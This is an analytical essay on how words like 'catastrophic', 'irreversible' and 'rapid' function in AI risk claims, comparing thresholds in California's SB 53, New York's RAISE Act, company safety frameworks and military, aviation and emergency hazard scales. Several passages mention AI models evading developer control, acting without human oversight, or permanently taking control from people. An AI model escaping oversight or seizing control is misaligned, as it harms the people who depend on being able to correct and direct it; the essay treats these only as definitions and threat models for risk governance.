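# What "catastrophic", "irreversible" and "rapid" mean in claims about AI risk

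## What an urgency word adds to a risk claim

Governments, companies and researchers often describe the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) as "catastrophic", "irreversible", "rapid" or "imminent". These are urgency words, which express how bad a harm would be, how long it would last or how soon it would come. A risk claim is a statement that some harm may happen. A complete one would give the harm's cause, size, time, probability and degree of recoverability, but in public statements an urgency word often replaces one of these. Legislators use such words in statutes, companies in safety policies and researchers in survey questions, and they do not all mean the same thing by them.

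The following sentence is invented, but it has the form of many public warnings:

> AI could rapidly cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.

It sounds definite, yet it leaves at least seven things open:

- Which systems? "AI" covers a chatbot on sale today, a narrow program for designing proteins, and general systems that nobody has built yet.
- How much harm? Deaths, money and lost political freedom are different measures, and the sentence contains none of them.
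- To whom? It might be one city, one country or everyone alive.
- By when? "Rapidly" could describe how soon the harm begins or how fast it unfolds once it has begun, and neither reading comes with a date.
- How likely? "Could" fits anything with a probability above zero.
- Recoverable by whom? A rich state may be able to rebuild a power grid that a poor one cannot.
- Compared with what? The speaker may have in mind other technologies, other disasters, or the harm that AI has done so far.

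Suppose a financial regulator and a researcher on human extinction both sign the sentence. The regulator is thinking of trading programs that set off a crash in one afternoon and destroy savings that households never recover. The researcher is thinking of a future system that permanently takes control away from people within weeks. They agree on very little beyond the wording, so evidence that markets now have better circuit breakers would reassure the regulator but not the researcher.

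### The words in two official texts

Some official wording comes close to the invented sentence. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union affirmed a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models. The Declaration specifies the systems it covers, which are highly capable general-purpose models and some narrow ones, at or beyond the level of the most advanced models of the day. It also names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, but gives no amount of harm, date or probability. The word "even" ranks "catastrophic" above "serious", and the text is no more exact than that about size. It also lets each country classify risks according to national circumstances, so two signatories could classify the same risk differently and both keep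 to the text.

The Bletchley Declaration uses "rapid" to describe how fast AI itself is changing, and it doesn't use "irreversible" at all. The invented sentence is therefore stronger, because it says that the harm would be rapid and permanent. The meaning of "catastrophic" in the Declaration is open to interpretation. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members follow AI risk, one reader commented under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* that the wording stops short of AI takeover or the death of everyone, and graded it "maybe B+". The Declaration mentions neither outcome, but the word "catastrophic" doesn't exclude them, so a signatory could honestly have signed with them in mind.

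In *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) in 2023, participants asked how to reduce such risks given "diverse opinions" on their severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability. The same four points appear in the invented sentence, where "catastrophic" concerns severity, "could" probability, "rapidly" time sensitivity and "irreversible" recoverability.

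The participants expected trouble agreeing on what a "catastrophe" is. One of their own examples, widespread irreversible addiction to a technology for which no single party is responsible, also shows how much "irreversible" can leave unclear. Individual people recover from addictions, so the word presumably describes the habits of a whole population, but readers have to work that out. SCAI recommended setting warning signs and thresholds in advance for computing power, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, job losses, lawsuits and cyberattacks, among other things. Governments could use these thresholds to decide when to act, but the thresholds would not settle how bad an outcome must be to count as "catastrophic".

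### Ambiguity, vagueness and context

A word can leave a claim open in several ways, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. A "light coat" may be pale or may weigh little. "Rapidly" in the example sentence is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean that something starts soon or that it happens quickly once it starts. The speaker can remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning.

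A word is vague when a single meaning of it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. Van Rooij explains in *Vagueness and linguistics* that philosophers discuss vagueness in terms of tolerance, meaning that a vague word is insensitive to small changes in the things it describes. A warm bath that cools by a tenth of a degree is still warm, though enough of these small drops will make it cold. Similarly, if a disaster that kills 100,000 people is catastrophic, so is one that kills 99,999, and subtracting one life at a time never reaches a natural place to stop. Somebody therefore has to stipulate a severity threshold, the amount of harm at which the label begins to apply. Some laws and company policies set it as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Any such threshold will look arbitrary to people whose case falls just on the wrong side of it.

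Context dependence is a separate problem. "Late" means the same in Oslo and Madrid, but dinner at nine is late in Oslo and ordinary in Madrid because the standard differs. Naming the setting solves this problem but doesn't remove vagueness, since even in Madrid some dinners are neither clearly late nor clearly on time.

### Where each word sits on its scale

"Rapid", "irreversible" and "catastrophic" are all gradable adjectives, which describe properties that come in degrees. But they behave quite differently, and linguists have tests that show how.

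Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, treat a gradable adjective as a kind of measure. "Expensive" takes a thing and returns its cost, which is a point on a scale. The plain statement that something is expensive then compares this cost with a standard:

*x* is expensive if cost(*x*) > *s*(*C*)

Here *C* is the comparison class, the similar things that the speaker has in mind, and *s*(*C*) is the norm for that class. Their example is NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission. Its cost was low for a space mission, so "Pathfinder was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions. The same statement is true in a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses, mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles.

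"Rapid" is a relative term, like "expensive". A harm that takes a year to unfold is rapid compared with sea-level rise but very slow compared with the spread of a computer worm. Two people could agree on every date in a forecast and still disagree about whether the harm is rapid, because they are comparing it with different things. The claim can't be checked until someone specifies the comparison.

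Other gradable adjectives need no comparison class, because their scale has an end that serves as the standard. Kennedy and McNally detect such scales with modifiers like "half" and "completely". A glass can be half full, but a rope cannot be half long, because a scale has a midpoint only if it has both a top and a bottom. No one can be completely tall, either. Opposites share a scale but run in opposite directions, so a cup filled to the maximum is not empty at all. The scales for "full", "closed" and "invisible" have endpoints, while those for "long", "expensive" and "old" do not.

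"Irreversible" behaves like "invisible" in the same tests. "Completely irreversible" and "partly irreversible" are ordinary English, but "completely rapid" is not. Strictly, then, "irreversible" means that nothing can be undone. A strict claim that damage is irreversible is therefore much easier to refute than a claim that it is rapid, because the claim is false if anyone repairs part of the damage.

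People seldom hold one another to the strict sense of words like "empty" and "full". They call a theatre with six people in it "empty", and a driver with a "full" tank may still top it up. Kennedy and McNally offer one explanation, which is that such sentences are literally false but close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, with the context determining how close is close enough. Someone who warns that harm from AI would be "irreversible" may mean that undoing it would take a century, or that it would cost more than any government would pay, and a listener cannot tell from the word how loosely the speaker is using it. The linguist Carita Paradis goes further in *Adjectives and boundedness*, arguing that context can turn an adjective with a boundary into one without. "A more irreversible step" might be an example, since it treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, and the word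 then needs a comparison after all.

"Catastrophic" fits neither pattern well. The closest account comes from Morzycki (2010), in *Adjectival Extremeness*, a study of words such as "gigantic", "destitute" and "excellent". His model is a speedometer. The dial has a highest mark, and a driver who goes past it can report only that the car is going far too fast. In a conversation, he proposes, speakers likewise attend to a limited range of degrees, the ones they think worth telling apart. "Big" places a thing within that range. "Gigantic" places it beyond the last mark:

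*x* is gigantic if size(*x*) > max(*R*)

where *R* is the range in play. Words of this kind go well with "absolutely" and "downright" and badly with "very". "Catastrophic" is not in Morzycki's lists of examples, but it passes: "downright catastrophic" is idiomatic, and "very catastrophic" sounds slightly off.

An extreme adjective can describe something that is not at the top of its scale. Paradis had held that these adjectives stand for the scale's ultimate point. Morzycki replies that "Godzilla is gigantic but could be bigger" makes sense, whereas "the glass is full but could be fuller" sounds contradictory. Similarly, a flood can be catastrophic and could still have been worse. So extinction is not part of the meaning of "catastrophic", and the word begins to apply where the range of harm under discussion ends.

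That limit depends on context. All Olympic athletes are outstanding, but calling one of them downright outstanding still makes sense, because listeners raise the standard and still take the word to mean something extreme. Similarly, "catastrophic" should keep its force among people who plan for pandemics but start at a much higher death toll than it does among people who insure warehouses. The word doesn't distinguish between harms above the limit. Ten thousand deaths and a billion deaths are both beyond the top of a scale designed for industrial accidents. This seems to me the most serious weakness of "catastrophic" in a risk claim, since the differences it hides matter most for policy.

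The most serious weakness of "catastrophic" in a risk claim is that it hides the differences that matter most for policy.

Extreme adjectives can also be used to object or to exaggerate, and both uses matter for warnings. If someone says that Clyde is not particularly wealthy, the reply "No, he's destitute" rejects the range of wealth that the first speaker had assumed. Similarly, a person who answers "AI carries some risks" with "No, catastrophic ones" is disputing which outcomes deserve discussion at all. Morzycki counts hyperbole among the main uses of these words, so a sceptic can hear exaggeration in a sentence that its author meant literally, without either of them misunderstanding English. These claims rest largely on linguists' judgements of which sentences sound right, and Morzycki notes that speakers vary. Such judgements don't measure what the public takes from a warning about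 AI.

Without the urgency words, the example sentence becomes "AI could cause harm", which hardly anyone disputes. The urgency words add content, but that content depends on a range, a slack and a comparison class that the listener has to guess.

### Three questions behind "calibration"

Critics of loose warnings often ask for "calibrated" language, by which they can mean the definition of a word, the evidence for using it, or a forecaster's record.

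An urgency word is useful only if speaker and listener attach the same meaning to it. If a minister says "catastrophic" and means thousands of deaths, but the audience takes it to mean the end of humanity, the audience will misunderstand the claim, however good the minister's evidence is. Defining the word may help, provided that the audience knows the definition.

People can agree on what an urgency word means without having evidence that it applies. Two engineers may agree that "rapid" means "within a month" but have no data on whether the harm in question could unfold that quickly. To find out, they would have to look at experiments and records of past incidents rather than refine the definition further. An urgency word is calibrated when speaker and listener take it to mean the same range and the speaker uses stronger words only when the evidence is stronger.

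Forecasters are well calibrated when their probabilities match outcomes. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 200 events is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them occur. Testing this requires numerical probabilities and many settled cases. The example sentence can't be tested this way because "could" isn't a numerical probability, and human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecast. We can only check the forecaster's record on other questions.

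A forecaster can be accurate and still be misunderstood. One with an excellent record may write "very low" for a probability of 2 per cent, and a reader may take the phrase to mean one in a million. Shared meaning still has some priority, because two probabilities are comparable only if they concern the same event. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, they may disagree about AI, or the first may be counting only extinction while the second includes any disaster that kills a thousand people. Resolution criteria, which specify in advance what observations would make a forecast true or false, would show which explanation is correct.

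## "Catastrophic" in law, company policy and hazard scales

"Catastrophic" describes the most severe harms under discussion, so anyone who uses the word in a rule has to decide how severe a harm must be to count. Lawmakers in California and New York set thresholds for casualties and financial damage. AI companies have used far higher numbers, or none at all. Safety engineers and emergency planners also use "catastrophic" as an official severity grade, and one American military scale applies it to hazards that could cause a single death.

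### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It regulates "frontier" developers, which are those that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. For a risk to be "catastrophic" under the Act, all of the following have to be true:

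- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

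Readers often misunderstand the last item. The statutory phrase is "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so at least one of the listed behaviours is required in addition to the casualties or damage. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, keeps this structure when paraphrasing the definition. But the accompanying commentary describes the definition as also including "additional model behaviors, such as evading developer control", which makes the behaviours sound like separate ways to meet it.

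The two readings give different results. Suppose a hospital follows a frontier model's advice on drug doses and an error kills 60 people. The death toll is high enough, but the deaths probably fall outside the definition because the model built no weapon, did not escape anyone's control and did nothing that resembles murder or theft. Now suppose a model escapes its developer's control and harms no one. On the correct reading, the escape matters only if the developer could foresee that such an escape might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The mistaken reading would make it catastrophic even without that foreseeable risk.

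The sentence is also ambiguous. Grammatically, "arising from a single incident" could apply to property damage alone or to casualties as well, but a court would be much more likely to apply it to both. If it applied only to damage, deaths would count even if they were spread over many incidents and the model did nothing on the list. The list would then have no bearing on deaths from a biological weapon, the harm it most obviously concerns.

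Summaries also tend to omit "serious injury". Gluck's commentary shortens the threshold to "50+ deaths", which leaves out the injured and treats 50 casualties as enough, when the Act requires at least 51. Leaving out the injured is the larger error, because a chemical release that kills 10 people and seriously injures 60 is well over the Act's threshold but far short of 50 deaths.

The Act's definition sets a number but is still partly vague. The Act defines "property" and "model weight" but not "serious injury" or "single incident", both of which have borderline cases. Only the words "foreseeable" and "material" indicate how probable the harm must be. The definition also sets no time limit and does not require lasting damage, so a property loss that insurers reimburse within a year counts as much as one that is never repaired. California's legislators specified the cause and size of the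 harm but left the other parts of a complete risk claim open.

They also excluded some harms regardless of size. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, or from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute. Gluck also notes that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property. SB 53 would therefore be little help to the regulator who worried about trading programs setting off a crash, even if the crash wiped out a large amount of savings.

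The Act attaches legal duties to catastrophic risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The Act also has a separate category, "critical safety incident", and parts of its definition set a much lower threshold than the one for catastrophic risk. For example, if a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt as a result, the developer must report it within 15 days.

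The numbers will be hard to change. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" is not on that list, so the legislature would have to take up any change itself. Inflation will lower the money threshold in real terms, but not the threshold of 50 people. At 2 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years' time will be worth about $820 million in today's money.

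### How 100 became 50

The threshold was different when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 16 July 2025. The bill then required death of or serious injury to more than 100 people. The committee's synopsis, written by legislative staff, described catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage", leaving out serious injuries.

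The enacted figure is half as large. The change probably came with the Assembly amendments of 5 September, which, according to a later California Legislature analysis, turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The lower figure appears to extend the law's reach, but most of the other changes to the definition between July and enactment narrowed it.

The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the Act keeps only "single incident". If a model stole $100 million from each of eleven banks over a year, the thefts would have counted as one scheme worth $1.1 billion under the July text. Under the Act, a defence lawyer could argue that they were eleven incidents, each far below the threshold.

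The July text also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whereas the Act covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang has a frontier model write its malware and pick its targets but directs the attack itself, and sixty patients die when hospital systems fail. That death toll is above the new threshold of 50 and below the old one of 100, but the gang's oversight probably puts the incident outside the Act's definition. The lower threshold alone therefore doesn't show that California now counts more events as catastrophic.

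New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" to mean the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with amendments that replaced this term with "catastrophic risk" and, according to Gluck's comparison, made the definition identical to California's. The amendments also removed a causation test, which required the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm and the harm to be a "probable consequence" of that conduct.

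New York lawmakers adopted a stronger word while lowering the number of casualties it required from 100 to 51. They may have mainly wanted the two states' laws to agree, which would explain the change better than the idea that "catastrophic" names a natural level of harm. Agreement is useful to companies that have to comply with both laws, but it doesn't establish how bad a catastrophe is.

### Company definitions

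Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sets out the company's safety measures for increasingly capable models, defined catastrophic risks as risks of large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if that means only 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, these figures are about 40 and 200 times California's.

The 2023 definition was stricter about causes too. An AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and the devastation had to be something that would not have happened otherwise. SB 53 requires only a material contribution. If terrorists who could have made a pathogen unaided use a model to save some months of work, the model may well have contributed materially to the deaths, but it is hard to say that the deaths would not have occurred without it. Anthropic also excluded broader social processes in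 which AI plays an indirect part, calling them important but outside the document's scope.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, sets no general numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, and gives as examples threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its "plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition. The company addresses specific legal thresholds, such as those in SB 53, in separate compliance documents, so the meaning of the term depends on which document it appears in.

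This meaning is probably not plain. In ordinary English, a flood or a factory explosion can be catastrophic without destabilising the world. Anthropic's examples are near the extreme end of what the word covers, so the footnote partly stipulates a meaning while appealing to the ordinary one. Elsewhere in the policy, "catastrophic harm" from novel chemical and biological weapons means consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Governments reported about seven million deaths from that disease to the World Health Organization, and the true toll was certainly higher. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the comparison is based on deaths, economic losses or both, and it gives no such benchmark for known weapons, which the policy treats separately.

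There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out. Nobody can forecast whether the misuse of a model would kill 900 people or 1,100, so a cut-off of 1,000 deaths would seldom help an engineer make a decision. The policy's practical thresholds concern what a model can do, such as whether it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators can at least partly investigate that without estimating a death toll.

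But the 2026 wording makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an event counts as catastrophic. If a model directly caused a power failure that killed 3,000 people, the 2023 wording would have covered it. Under the 2026 wording, one reader could say that 3,000 deaths are obviously a catastrophe, another could reply that global systems remained stable, and both would be relying on the plain meaning. The same policy describes sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, and it sets a rate for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, so Anthropic is still precise in some places.

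OpenAI moved in the other direction, from a loose definition of "catastrophic" to a more definite one of "severe". Its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), counted as catastrophic any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", and explicitly included existential risk. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* instead defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI called this a high bar and said that its safety work also covers many harms below it.

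OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a far lower threshold for "severe harm". It covers "systemic" risks, OpenAI's term for both California's catastrophic risks and the European Union's systemic risks. The definition refers to foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. These thresholds differ from California's because they again leave out "serious injury". The definition says "including", so OpenAI may still treat mass injuries as severe harm, and the framework states that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

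An incident that killed 60 people would thus be "severe harm" in one OpenAI framework and fall far short of it in the other. OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. The warning is fair, but it covers only "catastrophic" and not "severe", the word for which the two frameworks set different thresholds.

These figures may change. The Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. On 1 September the company was still applying it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. "Critical" is a level of ability, and here it means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws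 and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI was not claiming that thousands of people would die. Whether the ability leads to such harm also depends on who could use the model, what they would attack and how well the defences would hold.

Google DeepMind also ties its term, "severe", to a model's abilities. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of money. It is closer to Anthropic's 2026 approach than to OpenAI's, although Anthropic prefers the word "catastrophic".

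### Where "catastrophic" is an official grade

Engineers used "catastrophic" as a defined severity category long before anyone wrote a policy for AI. MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety, sorts possible mishaps into four categories called catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause one death, one permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Faulty brakes that could kill a vehicle's driver are therefore a catastrophic hazard under this standard.

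The standard grades a hazard's severity and probability separately, then combines the two grades into a level of risk. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable". A catastrophic hazard counts as a high risk if it is frequent and a medium risk if it is improbable. The level of risk determines how senior an official must be to accept it on the military's behalf. "Catastrophic" describes only severity, so the engineer has to record the probability separately. Public warnings about AI often don't state a separate probability, so readers have to infer both severity and probability from the word.

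American and European aviation regulators call a failure condition catastrophic if it would result in multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The term applies equally to the loss of a regional plane with 50 people on board and a long-haul jet with 400. For large aeroplanes, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, and the condition's average probability must be about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

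European guidance explains where that probability came from. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left an allowance of one in ten million per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

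10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The guidance states that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. But critics can see and dispute each step of the calculation, which is based on millions of flight hours. No developer of frontier models has a comparable record from which to calculate an acceptable rate of catastrophes.

The British government's National Risk Register grades the impact of emergencies from 1 to 5: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. For deaths, the boundaries between the grades are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000. An emergency is graded catastrophic for deaths if it kills more than 1,000 people, and catastrophic for economic impact if it costs tens of billions of pounds. Officials then combine the grades for several kinds of impact, including disruption to essential services, into an overall grade. The scale separates small emergencies finely, but its top grade has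 no upper limit. Like any extreme adjective, "catastrophic" doesn't distinguish between events above its threshold, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people and a pandemic that kills several hundred thousand get the same grade for deaths.

Australia's fire services use "catastrophic" to describe forecast conditions. Since September 2022 the national fire danger ratings have been moderate, high, extreme and catastrophic, and the top rating applies when an index of expected fire behaviour reaches 100. On a catastrophic day the official advice is to leave areas at risk of bushfire to survive. The rating means that a fire, if one started, would be exceptionally dangerous, so it can be correct even if nobody dies or no fire starts. Warnings about AI systems often have the same conditional form, but the fire rating applies to a specific district and day, and residents know what to do when they hear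 it.

### The thresholds compared

The table compares these definitions. Its last column divides the money threshold by the number of people where a definition includes both.

| Source | Term | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 bill | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
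| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Catastrophic risk | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Catastrophic risk | No general number; COVID-19 as yardstick for novel weapons | None | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
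| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm (examples) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Severe harm | None | None | None |
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic | One killed or permanently and totally disabled | At least $10 million | $10 million |
| Aircraft certification | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | None | None |
| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic (top mark) | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | About £10 million |
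| Australian fire danger ratings | Catastrophic | None; fire index of 100 or more | None | None |

The minimum number of deaths that counts as "catastrophic" ranges from one to several million across these fields. A speaker who moves between fields without naming the scale could misjudge the number a listener has in mind by a factor of more than a million.

### What the money-to-casualty ratio shows

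An incident can meet most of these thresholds by causing either enough casualties or enough monetary damage. Lawyers call each alternative a limb. The ratio in the last column shows which limb a growing incident reaches first.

Let *N* be the threshold for people and *M* the threshold for money. Suppose that an incident does *k* dollars of damage for every person it kills or seriously injures, and that *k* stays the same as the incident grows. By the time there are *N* casualties, the damage is *k* × *N*. The incident has already passed the money limb if that product is greater than *M*, which means that

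*k* > *M* / *N*

SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion in damage and 50 casualties give a ratio of $20 million per casualty. An incident that does more damage than that per casualty reaches the damage threshold first. A release of nerve gas in a railway station harms many people but damages little property, so it reaches the casualty threshold first. An attack that wipes the records of several banks may injure nobody, in which case it counts as catastrophic only if it does enough financial damage.

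An AI-assisted pandemic with a profile similar to COVID-19's would reach the casualty threshold of every definition in the table before the monetary one. The International Monetary Fund estimated in early 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy roughly $14 trillion by 2024, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. These estimates imply a cost of less than $1 million per death, far below every ratio in the table.

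Legislators doubled the ratio when they lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and left the money threshold at $1 billion. As a result, some incidents that would have met the money threshold first now meet the casualty threshold first. For example, an incident that does $15 million of damage per casualty would have qualified under the July 2025 bill at 67 casualties, when the damage passed $1 billion. Under the Act it qualifies at 51 casualties, when the damage is $765 million.

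The $20 million ratio comes from dividing one round number in SB 53 by another, and it treats a serious injury as equal to a death, so it is not the price that California puts on a life. The United States Department of Transportation does use such a value when it weighs the cost of safety measures. In recent years that value has been a little over $13 million per death prevented, based on studies of what people pay or accept for small changes in risk.

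Dividing the companies' damage figure by their casualty figure is much less informative, because both are vague. "Thousands" could mean anything from 2,000 to nearly 10,000, and "hundreds of billions" anything from $200 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The $100 million per casualty in the table uses the bottom of both ranges, but other combinations give anything from about $20 million to about $500 million. The wording therefore determines which threshold an incident would reach first only if its damage per casualty falls outside that range.

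Whether an incident meets the $1 billion damage threshold also depends on where it happens. A fire that destroys 2,000 houses in Los Angeles can easily pass $1 billion, while the same fire in a poor city might destroy property worth a fiftieth as much and leave its victims worse off. An either-or rule also excludes incidents that come close to both thresholds. An incident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property is not catastrophic under SB 53, though one that seriously injures 51 and destroys nothing can be. Legislators could have avoided this by adding the two fractions together, so that an incident qualifies when casualties / 50 + damage / $1 billion is greater than 1. The first incident would then score 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and qualify. The drawback is that this rule would treat $20 million of property as equivalent to one casualty, which a legislature might not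 want to write into law.

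## "Catastrophic", "existential" and "extreme" in research and surveys

Researchers who study threats to the whole world reserve "catastrophic" for much larger disasters than California's legislators do. They use "existential" for losses that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, because they include everything humanity would otherwise have gone on to do. Survey designers have borrowed both words, and the probabilities that experts report depend on which definition they were given as well as on what they believe about AI.

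### Large disasters and lost futures

In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small to count as a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would be large enough. They deliberately left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise boundary. Writers who quote only the figure of 10 million deaths present a clear case as a severity threshold and omit this range, across which the death toll varies a thousandfold. By the estimates given earlier, COVID-19 exceeded both 10 million deaths and $10 trillion in costs.

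An existential catastrophe is defined by permanent loss, not just by scale. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. On either definition, a war that kills half of humanity isn't an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuild, but a permanent world dictatorship may be one even if it comes to power with little bloodshed.

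Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". If machines killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own, someone reading the definition literally could argue that no existential catastrophe had happened, because intelligent life from Earth would still be thriving. A survey question about "human extinction" would clearly cover this outcome.

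*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. The definition has to include disruption for existential risk to be a subset, because if only deaths counted, a bloodless and permanent dictatorship would be existential but not catastrophic.

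"Extreme" has no settled rank among these terms. In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues gave as examples of extreme harm tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption to the social and political order. Those death tolls are hundreds of times smaller than Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker for "catastrophic". By these definitions, a speaker who switches from "catastrophic" to "extreme" for emphasis may be making a weaker claim.

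Many speakers use these words interchangeably. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that it is "often unclear" whether "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" name distinct categories or mean the same thing. They find that "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" appear to be synonyms in an article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Critics of the debate also blur such terms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" when he objected to all of them. These few chosen examples show that the confusion exists on both sides, but not how common it is.

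Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, since that is what most people in the present debate are arguing about. This would make the term easier to understand, but it would leave no name for Ord's permanent dystopia, which loss of control over AI might bring about. Large numbers of people might survive but never again be able to direct the systems that govern them.

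### One event or many

Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis, in which the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions over the years that together weaken a society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

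Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated news has made public debate almost impossible, criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She describes how these problems could spread through economic, political and military systems. A local failure overloads connected systems, feedback amplifies the damage, and past some threshold a small disturbance changes the whole system. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that such a path is coherent, but not how likely it is.

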